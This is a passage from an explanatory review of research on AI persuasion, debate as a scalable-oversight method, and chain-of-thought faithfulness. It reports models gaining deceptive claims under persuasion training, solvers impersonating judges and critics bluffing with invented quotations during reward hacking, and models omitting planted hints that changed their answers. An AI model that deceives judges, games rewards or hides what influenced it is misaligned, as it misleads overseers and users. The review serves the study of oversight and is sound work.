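In a market, persuaders usually compete even if they never answer each other. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) imitated this by having a model write two messages on the same subject and letting a simulated audience choose between them. The messages were sales pitches for electronics, statements by candidates for the US Congress, or social media posts about news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played the audience of 20 people with different personalities.

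El and Zou trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Meta Llama. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback added the task of predicting what each audience member thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

Training made the messages modestly more popular. A trained model's messages beat those of its untrained version between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time, depending on the task, the model and the method. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material for false or misleading claims, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

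| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
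| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou mostly report relative changes, which look large because the starting rates are low. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, from about nine pitches to about fifteen in a test of 1,024 products. The extra misrepresentation came with almost no change in the pitches' popularity. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback.

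The last row is an exception to the general pattern and shows that competition for an audience does not always reward falsehood. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation fell by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other. Llama began with the highest rate of the six, so it may have had more room to improve.

El and Zou also tested one trained model on people. Participants compared its sales pitches with those of the untrained version and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Misrepresentation can explain very little of this advantage. GPT-4o flagged it in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if all of those had won their comparisons, they would have raised the model's share from 50% to only about 51.3%. Most of the advantage must have come from something GPT-4o did not flag, such as wording, emphasis or the choice of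 which true facts to mention. That could include omitting cruxes, but El and Zou did not check for this.

### Persuading people about politics

The largest experiments used only human listeners. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a model, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

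One method resembled training a model to persuade, but it left the model unchanged. The researchers used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. In open models this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful earlier conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

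The number of factual claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same instructions made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others.

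Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether false claims were themselves persuasive or just a by-product of making so many claims. They told one large model to use fabricated information. Its inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims helped once they accounted for the total number of claims. These results favour the by-product explanation, although 2.5 points is a small increase to test it with.

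This differs from the Old Bailey game, where inventing evidence was associated with larger shifts in belief. The difference may be due to the listeners. The stubborn juror asked for decisive proof and had a guarantee that all the evidence was true, so an invented confession was very persuasive. The British participants had no such guarantee, and a plausible true statistic may have persuaded them as well as a false one.

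The number of claims may matter more than their accuracy in hiding a crux. In the conditions the researchers estimated were most persuasive, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. About 30% of the 22 were inaccurate. Even if all 22 had been true, a listener would have had trouble telling which ones the conclusion depended on. Rewarding persuasion could therefore encourage a model to bury its crux without encouraging it to lie. The experiments don't show that this happens, because the models argued for assigned positions and nobody recorded which claims were decisive for anyone.

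### Listeners who accept what sounds right

Apart from the British participants and the human evaluators, most listeners in these studies were models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether it had changed real people's minds, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotion. A persuader trained on a simulated juror may learn to cite official-looking documents because they persuade the juror, but this might work less well on people. Bozdag and colleagues (2026) describe another weakness of model listeners in the title of their paper, *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*.

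A speaker may be able to mislead a judge without trying to persuade it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The judges could see the image, and the researchers varied only the explanation that came with each answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. A plain justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, and a written-out chain of reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques lowered it by 12.5, no more than the ordinary explanations did.

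The judges also rejected fewer correct answers when they saw explanations. The explanations made them more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong. Vague text with no relevant content did not have this effect, so the explanation had to support the particular answer. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, which suggests not every judge has this weakness.

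This result makes screening out manipulation a weaker protection for a judge, because an auditor looking for threats or emotional appeals would pass a plain justification that misleads just as often. Cai and colleagues did not test an explanation that also named what would make the answer wrong. It might have led the judges to check the image more carefully, or it might have reassured them further.

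Training can exploit this weakness even when the model has no assigned side. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and then train on the answers it had accepted. The output format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Models from other families also accepted many of the wrong answers, and a panel that required three of these models to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not drift away from the model's accuracy.

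The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by no more than the model's error rate. The limit is 80 percentage points if 20% of the model's answers are correct, and 10 points if 90% are. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was right much more often and the gap shrank to about 9 points. The largest gaps therefore come from a deliberately weakened model.

Zhou also found a remedy for these problems. A judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, but when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted only 1.2%. This works when the judge can solve the problem unaided, as this one usually could. A purchasing manager could similarly read the file and choose a supplier before opening the memo. The manager would then be likely to notice the unconfirmed delivery date, but would have done most of the work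 that the memo was supposed to save.

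## Training debaters who rebut each other

An argument saves a judge little effort if the judge has to work out the answer first. In a debate, an opponent checks the argument and is rewarded for finding flaws, so the judge only has to examine the disputed point. If the answer depends on that point, the debate has revealed a crux. But a debate can also improve the verdict without anyone naming a crux.

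### How a debate could narrow to a crux

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them debate copies of themselves in a zero-sum game. Two agents, Alice and Bob, receive a question. Each states an answer, and they then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she concedes. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers and only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough. If both debaters used their best arguments, that question is a truth crux, because Alice would have raised a stronger objection if there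 were one.

Debate is meant to reveal the truth crux, and the passport needn't be a belief crux for either debater. Bob may have chosen Bali for its beaches, which nobody mentioned.

The same approach could let a judge check work that is too long to repeat. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and how many of those are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that in an idealised model with perfect play, a judge of modest ability could settle a very large class of problems this way.

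Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say this should be tested in each setting. They also wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of human debaters, dropped that rule, so a debater caught lying could still win if the rest of their case was strong enough.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

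Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tried the idea on people, mostly using physics questions with surprising answers. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the ways dishonest debaters evaded rebuttal. Some steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case. Others made several claims that were each correct but misleading together, much like paltering. The researchers changed the rules to counter both tactics. Debaters had to state separate claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round. They could also dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

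These changes did not solve what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any smaller prime factors. Alice, who is honest, says that it does. She relies on a test that can show a number to be composite without finding its factors, and she offers a proof that the test works. Bob picks some number X and makes two claims:

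- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both were true, the number would have no smaller factors. Alice knows that at least one is false, but she doesn't know which. If she could always tell, she could keep halving the range until she found a factor, which is believed to be impractical. Bob can likewise insist that one of the steps in her proof must be wrong, although he can't say which.

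The judge now has two long arguments and two debaters who each say the other's contains an error. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If Bob's argument can be split into 1,000 small claims and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Those 20 claims will almost certainly look as sound as any 20 from Alice's proof.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a debate fail, because Alice might persuade the judge that errors in her proof would be easy to find and errors in Bob's would not. They found arguments about physics that were harder to tell apart, and they describe how to produce them. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if that answer were wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions,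 the debater is either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that almost any conclusion would follow.

Neither the debater using this recipe nor its opponent knows where the error is, so the debater isn't hiding a known crux. The argument does have a truth crux, but the debate can't reveal it. The opponent's silence is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound, since the opponent may have no practical way to find the flaw.

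Barnes and Christiano considered whether a judge could spot such arguments by noticing that they aren't the reasons that led the debater to the belief. They rejected this test because honest debaters often fail it too. An expert may know an answer through intuition gained from hundreds of cases and then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. Debate can therefore push an honest debater to give reasons other than their crux, because the judge couldn't assess the crux itself.

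### What newer protocols assume

Theorists have since tried to design rules under which honest debaters win without impossible amounts of work. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponentially long computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption, but for a more limited class of problems. For many other problems, debaters must repeatedly break a question into smaller ones, and dishonest debaters can exploit this splitting with obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the splitting is needed because a version of the reasoning that a person can check may be too long for the AI to write out.

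The same three theorists proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice chooses which to pursue, ideally one where she thinks his estimate is badly wrong. Bob no longer has to locate an error. If he believes one claim in a thousand is false but doesn't know which, he can give each a probability of 99.9%.

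This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't change it much. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 claims to all be true, and errors occur independently. The conclusion is about 37% likely if each claim is 99.9% likely, but about 90% likely if each is 99.99% likely. No judge could reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single claim, so the debate could not settle the conclusion. The theory also assumes that the claims eventually become simple enough to check correctly, and that Bob plays a best response to Alice's strategy.

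*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the stability requirement into the rules. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob can either pick one to pursue or show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses. In the paper's example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one at random, he will catch a false claim at least a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim would remove the majority and Bob might have to check all 50, so the new rules forbid that argument.

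The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each further split. If an argument had three layers of this kind, Bob would reach a false claim at the bottom in at least one debate in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would give him a 95% chance of reaching one, whereas the full argument would contain 970,299 claims at the bottom layer.

The sensitivity measure is roughly the number of separate ways an argument could fail. An argument with a single crux is acceptable because Bob knows what to challenge. In the supplier case, a recommendation that depends only on Alder's delivery date would pass easily, but one that depends on fifty independent claims would not, even though each claim is a crux. These rules give Alice a reason to rely on a few points that Bob can check, or on evidence strong enough to survive several mistakes.

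Li and colleagues prove more than the earlier work did about the same class of problems. In their protocol, honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers each question instead of an average over many. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts. But their theorems assume that the human judges the final small claims correctly. The theorems concern truth cruxes too, and would hold even if Alice's stated argument had nothing to do with how she reached her answer.

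### Early attempts at training

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. Two copies of a model based on Claude 2 read the passage and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and any quotations verified by a program. The reward was the judge's preference for the debater's answer.

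Earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent, so these debaters never saw each other's arguments. Each wrote one opening statement against an imagined opponent. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but the experimenters were also training the judge on correct answers. They found no strong relationship between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy. Rebuttal therefore can't explain the improvement, and the experimenters didn't ask the judge to focus on a single crux.

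In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters that could respond to each other, while keeping the judge fixed. They used the same kind of reading questions. The debaters were copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo tuned on earlier human verdicts. Each debater gave an opening speech, read the other's, and then gave a second speech. Training favoured speeches that left the judge more confident in the debater's assigned answer.

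Training for debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers trained a consultant, it became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. This fits the results of persuasion training without rebuttal, and it suggests that debate changes what models learn from being rewarded for winning.

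To find out why, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge saw. The table gives its accuracy with each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side only | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, neither having seen the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, each able to reply | 77% |

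Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points appeared without any rebuttal. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. The judge was also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that rebuttal had little effect on the judge's decisions.

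One of their transcripts suggests why. The debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling together. One quotes a relative's plans for a community with many children as evidence that the family are missionaries. The other quotes the grandfather talking about his hundred million dollars. In the second round, each says the other has misinterpreted the quotation. The disagreement has narrowed to what two remarks meant, which is progress, but a judge who can't read the story has no good way to settle it.

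Training made the debaters more informative. After training, they quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech repeated quotes from its first. Arguments that persuaded the trained judge also persuaded an untrained GPT-4o judge much more consistently in debate than in consultancy. More quotations make the judge more likely to see the decisive passage, but the researchers did not check how often this happened.

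### A solver and a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the first debater, Alice, choose her own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdict provides the reward. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. One model plays both parts and learns from both. Alice and Bob each reason first, and neither the judge nor the other player sees that reasoning.

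The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in debate training. They compared debate with two methods that trained only Alice. In one, the same judge assessed her solution without hearing from a critic. The other rewarded her for actual correctness and served as an approximate upper limit. The table shows the best accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
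|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The researchers consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether Alice was right, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. This matters because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

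Without a critic, Alice used crude methods. She inserted comments that imitated the judge or Bob, used authoritative language, and declared some problems flawed. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained the impersonation. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Debate mostly removed the impersonation, though Alice still took mathematical shortcuts.

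#### Whether the critic found the decisive point

Bob developed two main tactics. One was to point out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified. The judge found this convincing, and it sometimes exposes what the solution depends on. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example whether it meant real or complex numbers. This usually doesn't expose what the solution depends on, and it rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues did not count how often Bob identified the error that made an answer wrong, so the stable verdicts don't show that he usually did.

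Bob also had an incentive to attack every solution. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when he was told to confirm correct solutions and raise only important flaws. The reward influenced his behavior more than the instructions did, as it had for the prosecutor in the Old Bailey game.

Without length limits, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, and preliminary runs failed. The researchers therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless something restrains it. A limit prevents Bob from overwhelming the judge with objections, but a critic that has found the crux may need more than 100 words to explain a subtle error and show why it matters.

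A weaker judge made matters worse. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to 50 words, Bob relied mainly on bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely said she had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy, which is some evidence that rebuttal itself can help during training. But Alice also wrote in capitals and accused Bob of misconduct, so verdicts improved even though neither debater had learned to identify the disputed point calmly and accurately.

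In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, whether Alice was right or wrong. He improved only slowly, but when they trained him to classify her solutions instead, he learned to do it accurately. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. So a critic that can recognize a wrong answer may still struggle to convince a judge that it is wrong.

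#### What a verdict on the final answer rewards

The judge in these experiments ruled on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. She could guess the answer, write a plausible derivation afterwards, and still earn full reward if the judge accepted the answer. Her private reasoning could contain the real basis of the solution, but the reward did not encourage her to reveal it. A critic who proved a step invalid would not have settled the debate, because a flawed derivation can end in the right answer. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself.

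A critic may still encourage some disclosure. If Bob regularly attacks skipped steps, Alice has a reason to write them down, as in the earlier model, where a rival's likely attack makes disclosure worthwhile. But she only has to show enough to survive the attack, and she can choose whichever derivation is easiest to defend.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, two members of the team, explain the purpose of the exchange in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, developers keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest. Bob may lie and still be doing his job, like a lawyer making the strongest possible case, as long as his attacks make Alice's answers correct and well-behaved. On this view, it doesn't matter much if Bob hides his own cruxes. But users never see the objections to Alice's answer, so they learn what it depends on only if Alice has learned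 to say so unprompted.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who make only true claims can still choose which ones to present, how to frame them and when to disclose them. Debaters therefore have a lot of freedom in how they argue, even when the verdict is correct.

### Critics that learned to object to everything

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, also with reinforcement learning, mathematics problems and a weaker judge. They had less success in keeping the critic honest. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy increased, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse.

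Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how hard the problems were. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, which could already solve most of the dataset, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model. That may be the reason, but the experiments differed in so many ways that nobody can yet say which one mattered. Both groups saw critics exploit the judge when the rules allowed it.

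In training runs with the same Qwen model and type of problem, the critic repeatedly and emphatically called solutions incomplete or inadequate without good grounds, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with two rounds, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The critic had learned from its reward the tactic that British Parliamentary rules for the last speech are meant to prevent.

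The solver still became more accurate, which can happen because training compares solutions with one another. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It is a bad judge that rejects nearly everything, but correct solutions still get more reward on average and become more common. Better answers are therefore weak evidence that the critic found real flaws or that the debates would inform readers.

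### Trying prover-estimator debate with real models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions. The prover split an answer into supporting claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. At the end, a stronger model with access to the passage decided whether the last claim was true. The researchers trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover partly for finding claims where those probabilities were wrong.

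Neither player learned much. The one-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward remained mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate, the supporting claims strayed from the original question, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what training teaches. Their results fit that explanation, but training may simply have failed before the incentives could have any effect, since the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

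The experiment also couldn't test the protocol's main purpose, because Guan and Hou did not create arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. It does show that one of the theory's assumptions, that the prover's smaller claims support the larger one, is hard to meet in practice. If they don't support it, the debate may end at a claim that anyone can check but that is irrelevant to the answer, and settling that claim won't reveal a crux.

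### When a critic helps the judge

Other studies test when hearing a debate improves a judge's verdict, without training the models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave judges programming problems and logic puzzles, along with an answer from a stronger model. A critic then commented on the answer and could agree or disagree with it. Using five pairs of models, they compared debate with consultancy, in which only the answer's author argued for it.

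Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs, adding 7 to 16 points to a score that weights right and wrong answers equally, and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. In the two pairs without a benefit, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. This pattern is promising, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

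The improvement came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. A useful critic gave them something concrete, such as an input that made the program fail or an example that contradicted a proposed puzzle solution. These are about the clearest truth cruxes in any of the debate experiments. If the program fails on that input, the answer is wrong, and the judge can check this without assessing the rest of the argument.

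But rebuttal wasn't needed to bring them out. Keeping only the answer and the critic's first comment made no measurable difference. Arnesen and colleagues found a similar result, though the weakest judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments benefited from a reply. The first independent objection seems to supply most of the useful information, and further exchanges may matter mainly when the judge is easily bluffed.

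Human judges may respond differently from models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the judges in each experiment began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same. The final accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the judges were non-experts who started below that level.

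Results for model judges varied. Without an induced false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could be due to chance. These judges started out right far more often than the people did, so they had less room to improve and more answers that could change from right to wrong.

One part of the study comes close to testing whether a debate reached the underlying issue. Some judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. For instance, judges might learn from a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s that these aircraft had carried paying passengers, which should also help them answer whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a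 transfer of the benefit, but the reported p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not statistical evidence of transfer. Even a clear transfer would show only that judges had learned something general, not that a debater had said what the answer depended on.

### Whether persuasion generalises better than truth

Some researchers argue that rewarding persuasion has advantages. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Pourcel and colleagues, 2025) compared it with rewarding truth, using a system called DebateQD. The system improved the written instructions that told debaters how to argue, without changing the models' weights. It began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters used the current instructions to argue about QuALITY passages that the judge couldn't read. The system then discarded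 the weaker half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest.

The two conditions differed only in scoring. An instruction scored well under the persuasion objective if its debater won, while the truth objective scored a pair of instructions together, based on whether the judge chose the correct answer.

The persuasion objective produced a smaller gap than the truth objective between accuracy on the questions used for selection and accuracy on new ones in 83% of the conditions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The exceptions were among the 32-billion-parameter models, where the truth objective did slightly better with 100 questions. Reedi and colleagues suggest that having to convince a sceptical judge encourages reasoning that carries over to new cases.

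A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better performance. Instructions that yield 78% accuracy during selection and 70% on new questions have an eight-point gap, but they help the judge on new questions as much as instructions that yield 70% on both. The truth objective often achieved higher accuracy during selection, which widens its gap. More usefully, persuasion also frequently matched or exceeded the truth objective's accuracy on new questions. Some conditions used as few as three questions for selection, so instructions chosen for their accuracy on those questions unsurprisingly did not generalise well.

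None of this shows that the debaters disclosed their cruxes. The judge could have reached the right answer because one side had better quotations, as in the work of Arnesen and colleagues. In the example run that Reedi and colleagues describe in most detail, the rationality family led for most of the contest, but the deception family overtook it in the last two generations. The deception family's starting instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues advise against using the persuasion objective alone, because it can reward deceptive strategies, and suggest combining it with a reward for truth.

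## Whether a model's public reasons match what moved it

A judge in these debates could check some of a debater's claims, but could not tell whether those claims were what had convinced the debater. Researchers who study how models explain their answers can test this by planting a reason in the question, confirming that it changed the answer, and then checking whether the explanation mentions it.

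### The planted-hint test

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about viruses and picks B. An experimenter repeats the question in a new conversation but adds, "My professor thinks the answer is C." The model now picks C and justifies it with a paragraph on how the virus copies its genome. The professor's opinion is a crux for the second answer, because the model picks B without it. If the explanation omits this influence, it is unfaithful, meaning the stated reasons don't match what produced the answer. If the model had stayed with B, the experimenter wouldn't count the question, because there would be no influence to report.

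Omissions are hard to test for because someone has to specify what the model should have said. Planting the professor's opinion avoids this problem, since the experimenter then knows what the model should have mentioned. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output. All 50 tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading.

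The test is still narrower than a test of crux disclosure. The experimenter knows about only one consideration, so a model could pass by mentioning the professor, even if it left out everything else its answer depended on.

Scoring also requires judgment. A model may write that the professor favours C and then claim to have worked out C independently, and the scorer has to decide whether that counts as an admission. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that three automatic scoring methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. On hints that invite the model to agree with someone, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance.

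Models can also answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a hint seems to change 20 answers out of 100, but five of those would have changed without it. A model that admitted every real influence would then score only 75%. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a filtering method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that makes such tests less sensitive to this noise. Young limited the noise by having each model always choose the most probable next token.

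### How often models admit the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They biased prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models' answers followed the bias but their explanations did not mention it. These models predate those that developers now train to reason at length.

Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced it, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

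Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised these rates only modestly, and the improvement then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for more reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This fits the earlier argument about outcome-only rewards, which are the same whether or not the explanation is candid. But the models in these experiments didn't have to convince anyone, so the results don't show what training models to persuade would do.

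Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The share of influenced answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The difference between Chen's 39% for DeepSeek and Young's 90% is not reliable evidence of progress, because the two studies scored the explanations differently, and the scoring method alone can change the result substantially.

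Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their answers to the user. The answer corresponds to the memo in the supplier case, which is all the purchasing manager reads. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their output. That may be too strong, because an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it and leaves out a great deal. A keyword search can also find a mention of the professor without showing that the model said the professor influenced its choice. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

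Models don't always leave out the influences that look worst. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the model simply hid whatever made it look bad. The model may not mention a helpful hint because the hint agrees with its own working, while a harmful hint creates a conflict that it has to discuss.

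Models might treat a planted hint differently from the influences they meet in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tests models without planting anything. Each model answers, separately, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models say yes to both, or no to both, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a consistent preference for "yes" or "no" seems to explain the pattern better than anything the model writes. The rate of these contradictory pairs was as high as 13% for some models in commercial use, but 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on.

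Those last two figures measure something different from the planted-hint figures of 39% and 25%, which look far worse. Conmy's rates show how often this kind of contradiction occurs overall, whereas the hint tests count only cases where the experimenter already knows that something outside the argument changed the answer. A model that rarely contradicts itself can still fail to mention most of the hints that sway it.

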